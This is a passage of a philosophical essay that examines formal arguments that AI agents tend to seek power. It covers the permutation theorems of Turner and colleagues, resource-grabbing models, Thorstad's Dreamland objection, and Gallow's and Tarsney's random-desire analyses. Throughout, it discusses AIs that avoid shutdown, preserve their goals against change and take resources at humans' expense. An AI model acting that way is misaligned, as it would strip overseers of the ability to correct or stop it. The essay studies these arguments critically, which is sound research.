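The simplest measure is uniform. With n outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1, each goal is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and the weight of a set of goals is its volume. This measure is definite, easy to calculate with and favours no outcome over another, but it depends on how utilities are scaled. Suppose an agent can have outcome X for certain, or toss a coin to get either Y or Z. If its utilities are uniform, it prefers X with probability 1/2. If we replace each utility with its square, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but low utilities become more common than high ones, and the agent prefers X with probability of about 46%. If we don't know the agent's goals, we have no reason to be uniform about the utilities rather than their squares. A uniform measure also cannot cover an infinite list of separate goals, because equal weights would add up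 either to zero or to infinity.

Tarsney offers a better way to express ignorance. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes should be exactly as likely as any permutation of it (the same utilities reshuffled among the outcomes), and the distribution should not rule out any utility function in advance. Both the uniform utilities and their squares satisfy these conditions, so there is no need to choose between them. If ties have probability zero, the symmetry alone gives k/(k + 1), since each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also uses permutations, to prove theorems about when the best behaviour tends to involve seeking power.

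Tarsney assumes a finite list of outcomes, and the symmetry depends on that list. In the shutdown example, a distribution that is symmetric over ten detailed outcomes favours staying on by nine to one, so it can't also be symmetric between "on" and "off". We therefore still have to choose which list of outcomes to treat symmetrically.

Permutation symmetry also makes the utility of a world with a million paperclips no more closely related to that of a world with a million and one than to that of a world with none. The same is true of Gallow's model of random desires, in which every world has the same expected utility, the possible utilities are symmetric around that value, and learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. An agent with such desires might love a million paperclips and hate a million and one. When there are many possible outcomes,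 these measures give almost no weight to anything like a paperclip maximiser.

A measure weighted towards simple goals avoids this. One version gives each goal a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description, so every extra bit halves the weight. "More paperclips are better" is short, so it gets far more weight than a very long table of unrelated utilities. Length matters because an AI has to store its goal. A table with just one bit for each of the 4⁴⁹ sequences in the pixel example would need about 3 × 10²⁹ bits, far more than all the world's computers can hold. Almost all the utility functions behind that "almost 100%" are therefore too long for any real machine to store.

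Weighting goals by simplicity can favour either staying on or being off. Suppose the AI with nine outcomes for staying on and one for being off wants exactly one of the ten and is indifferent among the rest. If the goal of being off takes 10 bits to describe and each of the others takes 15, the AI stays on with probability 9 × 2⁻¹⁵ / (9 × 2⁻¹⁵ + 2⁻¹⁰), or about 22%. If being off takes 20 bits instead, the probability is over 99%. The lengths also depend on the language used to describe the goals, and a language with a single symbol for "off" would make that goal very simple.

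Turner tried to show that weighting goals by simplicity can't make power-seeking goals negligible. A short piece of code can turn any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, by swapping the relevant outcomes. If the code adds 10 bits, the new goal has at least 1/1,024 of the old one's weight. A critic pointed out that the code also has to describe the environment, which could take far more than 100 bits, and Turner accepted that the guarantee gets weaker as environments become more complex. The real weight of power-seeking goals might still be much higher than this minimum, since many of them may have short descriptions of their own.

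The remaining option is to weight goals by how likely training is to produce them. This is the best candidate for the P(g) in the formula, because the worry about takeover concerns the AIs that people will actually build. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives, but sets the point aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

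Nobody knows how to calculate this measure. *Against Instrumental Convergence* sketches a crude substitute: take all programs, giving shorter ones more weight, discard those that fail some test, such as classifying a set of cat pictures correctly, and pick one of the rest at random. It predicts that most of the remaining programs would do what the test requires and little more. A mind that passed a test of running a paperclip factory might shut down when it had nothing better to do, or write bad Harry Potter fan fiction. But it also concedes that simple utility maximisers may be the smallest programs that can pass, in which case the procedure would tend to select them.

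## Counting goals by permutation: the power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues built their 2021 theorems on permutations, which are much easier to count than the goals that training might produce. They start with any assignment of rewards to outcomes, consider every way of reshuffling those rewards, and prove that in many environments at least half of the reshuffled versions favour keeping options open. Most later theorems about power-seeking extend their model.

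### States, rewards and discounting

The model is a Markov decision process, like the Pac-Man example above, with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent's action leads either to one particular state or to one of several with fixed probabilities. A reward function, which represents a final goal, gives each state a number, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

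Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its size. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. A reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible discounted total, and the optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the total that such a policy achieves starting from s.

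### Power as an average

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. By this definition money gives people power, and tying them up takes it away. To measure the power of a state, they work out its optimal value under each of many reward functions and take the average, with two adjustments. They subtract the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer do anything about it. They also multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because otherwise the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1. In symbols,

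POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s now and E means the average over reward functions. In words, a state's power is the average, over goals, of the best reward per step that an agent starting there could obtain in the future.

Suppose that, under a single reward function, the agent must leave a state with a reward of 5, and the best state it can then stay in has a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 5 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 23. Subtracting the 5 leaves 18, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 2, the agent's reward at every later step.

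Now suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is that state's average reward, 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, and one that can settle in the best of three has a power of 3/4.

These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If all of them rewarded only being off, no state would have more power than the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that would hold for any starting distribution of reward functions.

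### Most permutations

Suppose an agent can shut down, or it can stay on and settle in one of two other end states, A and B. Its rewards for the three are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and it is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are six possible orders:

| Reward for being off | Reward for A | Reward for B | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shuts down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shuts down |
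| 2 | 3 | 1 | stays on for A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stays on for A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stays on for B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stays on for B |

Four of the six favour staying on. The same would be true of any three different numbers, because only their order matters. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many permutations favour one choice as favour the other. They apply the same definition to distributions of rewards, by permuting which state gets which part of the distribution.

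The definition doesn't require a distribution over goals, but it still weights every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. AI designers, after all, usually try to choose a good reward function.

The table also shows that the count doesn't depend on anything specific to shutdown, since state A loses to the other two states by the same margin, four to two, and ties with being off if we compare only those two. Shutdown differs from A in that the agent can't leave it. A robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still pass through it, but to avoid staying off forever it has to avoid being off at all.

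### What the theorems prove

The main results compare sets of options. An option, in this sense, is a record of how much time the agent would spend in each state under some policy, with later steps discounted. One set contains a copy of another if we can swap the labels of some pairs of states and thereby turn every option in the other set into an option in this one. Turner and colleagues prove two things for every discount rate:

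- If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the state with more options has at least as much power for most permutations.
- If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal for most permutations. This requires that the agent can't reach the states on either side by taking some third action instead.

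In their own example, an agent chooses between two rooms and can't come back. Each room has two states. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either state, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and must leave the other immediately. Everything it could do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right better, because the right-hand room then offers everything that made the left attractive. Each reward function that favours the left can be paired in this way with a different one that favours the right, so those that favour the left can never be a majority.

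The options have to match step by step, and few environments are that regular. Suppose the agent in the table has to spend one step in a waiting room, where the reward is always 0, before it can enter A or B. It can still shut down at once, and no relabelling turns an immediate shutdown into a path through the waiting room. Staying on is now better only if γ times the larger of A's and B's rewards exceeds the reward for being off. This holds for four of the six permutations when γ = 0.9, for two when γ = 0.5, and for none when γ is below 1/3.

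Turner and colleagues deal with this by proving a separate theorem about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A delay doesn't lower that average, so the options only have to match in where they end up, which many more environments allow. Pac-Man is one of them, so for most permutations such an agent avoids the ghost, though an impatient agent might not.

Turner and colleagues show that the best policy doesn't always lead towards more power. In an example with the same figures as theirs, a patient agent can start in either the first or the second of three rooms. It can stay in any room forever, or move from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but it can never go back. Starting in the first room gives it more power, 3/4 against 2/3, because all three rooms remain available. But if either of the other rooms is the best, starting in the first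 only delays the agent, so with random rewards the more powerful start is optimal only a third of the time. The theorem about actions doesn't apply here, because no swapping of pairs of rooms turns everything the agent could do after starting in the second room into something it could do after starting in the first.

### Agents that are not optimal

These results concern agents that always find the best policy in a finite, fully observable environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument does not require optimal choice. They consider procedures that map a setting, such as a reward function, to a decision. Such a procedure is retargetable if permuting the setting can change its decision from one set of outcomes to another.

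The stronger version of the theorem also gives a ratio. If each setting that leads to shutdown has n permuted settings that lead to staying on, and no two shutdown settings share any of these, then at least n times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown. In the table, n is 2. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for A or for B in either shutdown row gives two rows in which the agent stays on, and the two shutdown rows have none of these in common.

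The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples picks an end state at random and ignores its reward function. Another has a dial with six positions and chooses death only at position 1. Both satisfy the theorem, but a procedure that always chooses death does not, because changing its setting has no effect. A random picker can stay on two thirds of the time without wanting to stay on. When Turner and Tadepalli write that decision-makers "tend to seek power", they are therefore describing the proportion of settings that lead to a certain result.

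The result also depends on whether the settings concern end states or actions. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible actions. If every action except climbing down were fatal, most permutations of rewards over end states would favour climbing down, because surviving makes many more end states reachable. But four fifths of the permutations of rewards over first actions would favour a fatal action. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents rewarded for actions as less worrying but also less useful.

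Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better training methods will be more retargetable. Suppose the agent gets rewards for the items it is carrying at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will make it leave. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. The agent will then stay and take the key in the first room if the key is worth more than the sword, and leave if the sword is worth more. They speculate that real-world training will go the same way. Today's methods can't produce an agent that stays switched on against its designers' wishes, whatever the reward, but more capable methods could, and most reward functions would then lead to agents that seek power.

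This is a good reason to expect capable AIs could seek power, but a weaker reason to expect they will, because a training method that responds to changes in the reward also gives developers more influence over the result. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results needn't be concerning if the AI's goals match human interests, but point out that nobody yet knows how to ensure this for highly intelligent agents.

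### A model with resources

Staying on is only one convergent subgoal. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier proved a theorem about resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They imagine a universe divided into separate regions. The agent can act in every region, and its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. Some actions require resources and some produce them, and the agent can spend resources from one region in another.

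The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point produces more, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, has enough resources to carry out a cheap lunch there, and could use the proceeds to do better elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from the region. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. For example, if the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most 10, and the resources would add 15 elsewhere, the agent will take them.

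In their example, every region of the universe is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and gives some regions more weight than others. It can burn a bit, ruining it permanently, to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it gives no weight to the region where humans live, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it burns some of the bits and turns others into 1s, leaving at most one 0. The agent changes the region in both cases.

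Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI able to use the resources of both Earth and space will do so, unless taking the Earth's would use up more resources than it gained. They think that unlikely, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. They are replying to critics who had argued that such an AI would ignore the Earth because space has so much more energy. The model also implies that the AI will trade with people only as long as trade gets it more than force would.

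The theorems hold whatever the agent wants in the other regions, so they don't require a count of goals. They do require an assumption about how much the agent cares about the region with people in it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we already knew an AI with no concern for humanity would treat people badly, and that the model gives no reason to expect such an AI. He adds that designers could easily give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it.

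That last suggestion is incomplete, because in the bit universe an agent that gives the human region a large weight fills it with 1s, whether or not the people there want 1s. Designers would have to give the agent the right preferences about the region, and strong preferences of the wrong kind could be worse than none. But Thorstad is right that the probability of indifference has to come from outside the model.

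### From staying on to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues write that agents of the kind they study "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues in the 2026 paper that it supports a different premise from the one the takeover argument needs. Thorstad takes the supported premise to be that an AI whose goal involves disempowering humanity would resist being shut down. That premise is a useful answer to anyone who says we could always turn a dangerous AI off. But it assumes that the AI already has such a goal, whereas the takeover argument was supposed to show that AIs with a wide range of goals would try to disempower us.

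Thorstad considers two ways of closing the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, partly so that people can't use them to restrict it. But getting rid of people might also remove options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can value its options without being prepared to cause a catastrophe to preserve them. The second is that the theorems are already about seeking power. But the word "power" is misleading here, because in the theorems it means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek power in this sense to save the whales. An agent that most wanted to be off could even seek it by shutting itself down.

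I think the objection is right about what the theorems prove. The model has only one agent. If there are people in its environment, their behaviour is part of the rules that determine the next state, and the theorems don't distinguish an AI that stays on by being useful from one that stays on by seizing power stations. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when, or why, power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. Still, an AI that prevents its operators from switching it off has already taken one decision away from them. If the theorems applied to real AIs, they would give a reason to expect some conflict with people, but they wouldn't show how far it would go.

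### Dreamland

Thorstad's other objection is to the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the agent prefers to enter it under most permutations. For example, if Dreamland has 98 states and the only alternatives are the end states A and B, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland for 98% of the permutations.

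Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have a problem whether they accept this conclusion or reject it. If they accept it, developers could easily remove the danger by telling their AIs about Dreamland, since most of the AIs would go there and count sheep. If they reject it, it is presumably because an intelligent agent would notice that the dream states are all much the same and value them about equally, which Thorstad finds plausible. But then adding states doesn't make an option more attractive, and we can no longer infer that agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is only one state. As with the last messages discussed earlier, the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

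One objection to the first half of the dilemma is that a real Dreamland would have to run on a computer, and an AI that stayed outside could build another computer, run the same program and do many other things. The options outside would then include a copy of Dreamland, so the count would favour staying out. An AI that valued its dreams would also have a reason to make sure, before it went in, that nobody could unplug the computer.

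The better reply, though, is to accept that the dream states are all much the same and to stop relying on the count. Consider an AI that wants paperclips in the outside world. Every state in Dreamland is about as bad for it as being off, because in either case it can do nothing more about the number of paperclips. If it stays on and outside Dreamland, it can choose among worlds with very different numbers of paperclips. It therefore has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, however many dream states there are.

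This explains why the original conclusion seemed reasonable, but it needs an extra premise, that the AI's goals are about things it can influence only by staying on. An AI that cared only about its own calculations might be content in Dreamland. The premise is plausible for AIs that companies build to get things done in the world, but it is a claim about which goals AIs will have, which a theorem about permutations can't establish.

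### Turner's later view

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from the theorems. In the abstract of a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) inferred that, because most agents' goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Turner later rejected this use of the results and regretted spending thousands of hours on them.

The main reason is that the 2021 paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In the training methods that developers mostly use, the reward determines how strongly each piece of behaviour changes the network. Turner argues that the network needn't end up with reward, or whatever the reward function describes, as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli already make this point in a footnote. If it is right, a theorem about most reward functions isn't automatically a theorem about most of the goals that trained AIs might have.

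Turner, who wrote two papers of counting arguments, also came to think that one can't predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities. Thorstad similarly objects that one can learn little about a trained agent from permuted values. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to extend the theorems to trained agents.

Turner hasn't withdrawn the proofs and still likes the mathematics. Turner thinks the 2022 paper is the more useful of the two, because it doesn't assume optimal behaviour and has some chance of applying to real training. Turner still takes several dangers from AI seriously, including governments misusing it, competition pushing companies to hand over economic decisions to it, and people turning AIs into agents and giving them very large projects. In that last case somebody has given the AI its task, so we can ask what that particular task would lead it to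 do.

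## Drawing an agent's desires at random: two analyses

Bostrom's argument should work even when nobody knows what task an AI has or what it wants. The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney each test it by drawing an agent's desires at random, assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and working out what it would probably do. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, though it contains "some grains of truth". Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent subgoal, but that this may not help much in predicting what an AI will do.

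### Preferring one act to another

Gallow gives each "world", a complete way history could go, a number for how much the agent would like it. We don't know these numbers, so Gallow uses the model of random desires described earlier. In that model, every world has the same expected value, its possible values are distributed symmetrically around that expected value, and the values of different worlds are independent.

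From these three assumptions, Gallow proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow's proof is more technical, but pairing up possible agents gives the idea. Let the average be 0, and suppose that one agent values a world full of paperclips at +3 and a world full of gardens at −2. An agent with every sign reversed, who values them at −3 and +2, is equally likely. The signs of its expected utilities are reversed too, so if the first agent would rather seize a power station than plant a garden, the second would rather plant the garden. Random agents therefore split evenly between the two acts, whatever the details of the decision.

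With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow proves that an agent choosing among n acts in a grand-world decision, where no two acts could lead to the same world, has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. That is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. To choose an act, the agent has to prefer it to each of the n − 1 others, and each of these preferences has probability 1/2. If they were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. But preferring the act to one alternative is evidence that the agent likes it a lot, which makes the agent more likely to prefer it to the others too. In the earlier shutdown example, the random last message was one of ten options, and the AI preferred it in only about one case in 2⁹, which is close to this minimum.

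That message did badly because its result was so uncertain. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and an average over many worlds is seldom extreme. Gallow measures how certain an act's result is by squaring the probability of each world it might bring about, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain result scores 1, a coin toss between two worlds scores about 0.71, and an equal chance of four worlds scores 0.5. If the agent's desires for all worlds follow the same bell curve, acts with higher scores are more likely to be the best. An agent offered these three acts would choose the certain one about 38% of the time, the coin toss 33% and the four-way gamble 29%, which matches Gallow's own illustration. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst of the three, but that doesn't matter to an agent looking for the best.

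Gallow doubts that this bias favours the subgoals on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent can't easily predict what it will then decide to do, so enhancement may leave more to chance. Survival may also leave more to chance if the agent is new and disruptive. In an online discussion of a draft of Gallow's paper, one reader suggested that an agent with this bias would get rid of other agents, because the world would then be more predictable. Gallow answered that even if the world afterwards were predictable, the attempt might not be, because it would depend on how people fought back. The reader replied that people often act predictably and are no different in this respect from other complicated physical systems.

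### More choices without survival

In decisions with several stages, Gallow finds a second bias, towards acts that leave the agent more choices later. It holds on both main theories of how a rational agent handles such decisions. A "resolute" agent chooses the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if another act later has higher expected utility. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do at later stages and takes that as given. An agent that can bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast, behaves like a resolute one.

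In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and see tomorrow's. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent gets the last one if it keeps waiting. Nine of its ten plans then begin with waiting. If its desires for the ten prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, it waits on the first day with probability 90%. The first prize has an even chance of beating any particular later prize, but only a one-in-ten chance of beating all nine.

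Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this is not a bias towards survival. An agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it can pull the trigger at most twice, and draw its desires for the five possible histories independently from one bell curve:

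| Plan | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Take the safe option at once | 100% |
| Pull the trigger once, then take the safe option | 83% |
| Pull the trigger twice | 69% |

The agent pulls the trigger at the start with a probability of about 64%, and allowing more rounds would raise that probability. Two of the three plans begin with pulling the trigger. They leave more to chance, but this only partly offsets their greater number.

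The game is unusual because its safe option keeps the agent alive but takes away its choices. Outside such games, a living agent normally has more choices than a dead one, so Gallow's bias will often favour survival. The example shows that survival gets this support only through the choices it brings, since Gallow's random agents have no general dislike of histories in which they die.

Gallow's third bias is towards keeping one's present desires, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. It may also care whether its desires change, so choosing *a* with changed desires counts as a third history. If the agent keeps its desires, it can choose the better of the first two histories. If its desires for the three histories are independent and have the same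 distribution, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. This works the same way as waiting for a prize, since changing its desires takes away one of the agent's choices.

Gallow doesn't think these biases make a catastrophe the likely result. People might threaten an agent's future choices, which gives it a reason to remove them, but they also force it to make more decisions, so it might face fewer in a world without people. Also, a bias in Gallow's sense only means that an act's probability is higher than 1/n. For example, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either.

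### Resources gathered early and used later

Gillen, in a comment collected in *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, objected that Gallow had left out the main point of the thesis, which is that resources and technology are useful because an agent can gather them early and use them later. None of Gallow's examples includes an act like that. Gillen proposed an example with a million time steps and a world described by a thousand numbers. At each step, the agent can change one number by 0.01. It can also use the first step to improve its technology, after which it can change a number by 0.1 at each step. Gillen expected that, for the vast majority of random utility functions, the agent would improve its technology first.

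Gallow replied that two biases would compete in such a case, because plans that begin by seeking power are more numerous but also leave more to chance. Gallow had "no idea" which effect would be larger, but did know that a resolute agent is as likely to prefer any one complete plan to another as the reverse. Gillen accepted this but thought the relevant question was how often the best plan begins with better technology. The best plan could almost always begin that way even if the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. Gillen added that neither bias applies if the example makes every result certain and keeps the number of available acts the same.

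A smaller version shows that both analyses can be right. Suppose an agent controls a dial that starts at 0. On its first move, it can turn the dial up by 1, turn it down by 1, or improve the motor. It then makes two more moves, turning the dial up or down each time, by 1 with the old motor or by 10 with the improved one. There are twelve possible histories, four for each first move.

If the agent's desires for the twelve histories are independent draws from one distribution, each history is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent therefore improves the motor with probability 1/3, as often as it makes either of the other first moves, and so has no bias towards better technology. Suppose instead that half of all agents want the dial to end as high as possible and the other half want it as low as possible. The new motor can reach 20 and −20, while the old one can't get beyond 3 and −3,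 so every agent improves the motor. But for any two histories that end at different positions, such as 20 and 3, half the agents still prefer each one.

The difference comes from Gallow's assumption of independence. Agents with independent desires might love a dial at 19 and hate one at 20, so the ability to move it a long way is worth nothing extra to them. Other readers in the same discussion objected to this assumption, because worlds that are alike should usually get similar values. Without it, Gallow's result about pairs of acts can still hold, since it requires only that agents with opposite desires are equally likely, but the minimum of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ no longer holds, because no agent in the second version of the dial example chooses a history that ends at 1.

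Gallow defended the distribution as the most natural and charitable one available, given the orthogonality thesis, and asked critics which one they would use instead. That is a reasonable request, but assuming that similar worlds get unrelated values isn't neutral either, because it excludes nearly all the goals for which resources are most obviously useful.

### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney doesn't assume that similar outcomes get similar values either, yet obtains stronger results. Besides the two conditions described earlier (that any reshuffling of utilities among outcomes is equally likely, and that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability), Tarsney assumes that an agent indifferent among all outcomes has probability zero, since it has no goals to pursue.

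These conditions don't require independence or that opposite desires be equally likely. Suppose we know that an agent gives two of three outcomes a utility of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. If it can choose between the first outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two, it prefers the certain outcome in two cases out of three. Gallow's assumptions would make the probability of that preference 50%, because they give equal weight to agents that like only one outcome. Tarsney assumes more in another respect, since Gallow's three basic assumptions allow an agent's desires to vary more widely for some worlds than for others.

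Tarsney then considers an agent choosing between two positions, such as having a resource and not having it. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and an agent's power in a position depends on which lotteries it could bring about from there. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the position with more of it, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney proves results for four definitions of having more power:

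| Definition | The more powerful position | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | offers every lottery the other does, and at least one more | strict |
| Interiority | offers every lottery the other does, with room to adjust each in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | meets the inclusion condition once we relabel the outcomes in the other position | weak |
| Permuted interiority | meets the interiority condition once we relabel the outcomes in the other position | strict |

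An example of inclusion is a choice between a position that offers only tea and one that offers tea or coffee. Agents that prefer coffee choose the second position. Agents that prefer tea don't mind which they choose, and Tarsney has them pick at random. If nobody is indifferent between the drinks, three quarters of agents choose the second position.

Interiority removes the indifference. Suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while another lets the agent raise any one of them to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can do better in the second position, so it chooses that position whatever its goal is.

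The permuted definitions apply to positions that offer different options. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, going down offers everything that going up does, plus the second lottery. But agents that prefer the first outcome to the second all go up, and agents with the opposite preference all go down. The second lottery only helps agents that would have gone down anyway, so equal numbers go up and down.

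Permuted interiority adds enough flexibility to change some agents' choices. Suppose going up gives three outcomes fixed probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, while going down gives them 25%, 50% and 25% and also lets the agent move five percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that much prefers the first outcome to the second still goes up, but one that cares little about the difference goes down, because it can then move some probability from its worst outcome to its best. With independent uniform utilities, about 57% of agents go down.

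Tarsney uses these results to support several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery available. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by staying idle, survival gives it that lottery and others. An agent that receives free information can always act as if it hadn't, so it loses no lotteries by learning more. General-purpose resources such as money and computing power may improve an agent's prospects in every direction, though Tarsney thinks this involves more idealisation.

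Gallow had warned that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is useful, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing. Tarsney answers that the first two results, though simple, imply that an agent may accept a cost or a risk to gain power. In the example with three equally likely outcomes, an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others has an expected utility of 0.33 without control and 0.4 with it. To get that control, it would accept up to a one-in-six chance of an outcome worth 0.

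Tarsney agrees that real choices rarely fit the inclusion or interiority definitions, because nearly every act rules out something that another act would have left open.

### Positions that can't be ranked

It would help to have a measure that ranked every position by power, in such a way that random agents always tended to choose more of it. Tarsney proves that no such ranking exists. With three outcomes, the proof compares these two positions:

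- In the first, the agent eliminates one outcome, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/2.
- In the second, the agent boosts one outcome to a probability of 3/5, and each of the others has a probability of 1/5.

An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 is easy to please and mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome. It gets an expected utility of 1 by eliminating that outcome, but only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 by boosting a good one. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 is hard to please. It gets 3/5 by boosting its favourite outcome, but only 1/2 by eliminating one of the others. More generally, an agent prefers elimination if the utility of its middle outcome is more than a third of the way from its lowest utility to its highest.

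We can't infer how many agents are easy to please from our ignorance about which outcome is which. A distribution can meet all of Tarsney's conditions while giving nearly all its weight to agents like the first one, or to agents like the second. A random agent will almost certainly choose elimination under one of these distributions and boosting under the other, so neither position can count as more powerful under both.

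One measure of power Tarsney considers takes the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all the sets. For the two positions above, the average is about 0.69 for elimination and 0.65 for boosting. Elimination is more powerful by this measure, but hard-to-please agents would still choose boosting. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know something about its desires, though not necessarily which outcomes it wants.

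### When near-absolute power is available

The problem is smaller when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, because the agent can choose its favourite outcome. Real agents can't be certain of anything, but expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more predictive for AIs that have a good chance of gaining such power.

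Even then, an agent has to weigh its chance of success against what it can already get. Suppose a failed attempt leads to the agent's worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent can get 3/5 by boosting its favourite, so it attempts to gain absolute power only if its chance of success is above 60%. The easy-to-please agent can already eliminate the one outcome it dislikes, so it has no reason to take any risk. Tarsney makes exceptions for both situations, those where seeking power has serious drawbacks for the agent and those where its prospects are already very good.

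Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. If AIs live in a world like that, we may learn little about them from convergence. So how useful Tarsney's theorems are for predicting a takeover depends on how far ahead of everyone else an AI is.

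One agent's power in this sense needn't come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney finds it plausible that one agent's power does come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way, but leaves the conditions for that to future work.

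### Why the verdicts differ

The two philosophers agree about the simplest cases. If an AI can shut down or choose one of nine other outcomes, and its desires for the ten outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, both methods give a 90% chance that it stays on. Gallow would attribute this to a bias towards having more choices, and Tarsney counts having more choices of this kind as a form of power.

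The two analyses differ more over which comparisons matter. Gallow, like Thorstad, asks what the agent would do rather than what would be useful for it to have. The decision then includes what the agent must give up or risk to get something, and Gallow puts no limits on either. Tarsney's first two definitions start with positions in which the agent gives nothing up. Gallow's result about pairs of acts therefore doesn't contradict Tarsney's theorems. Choosing a position gives the agent every plan available from it, and the best of many plans can easily be better than a single rival, even if each plan is evenly matched with that rival.

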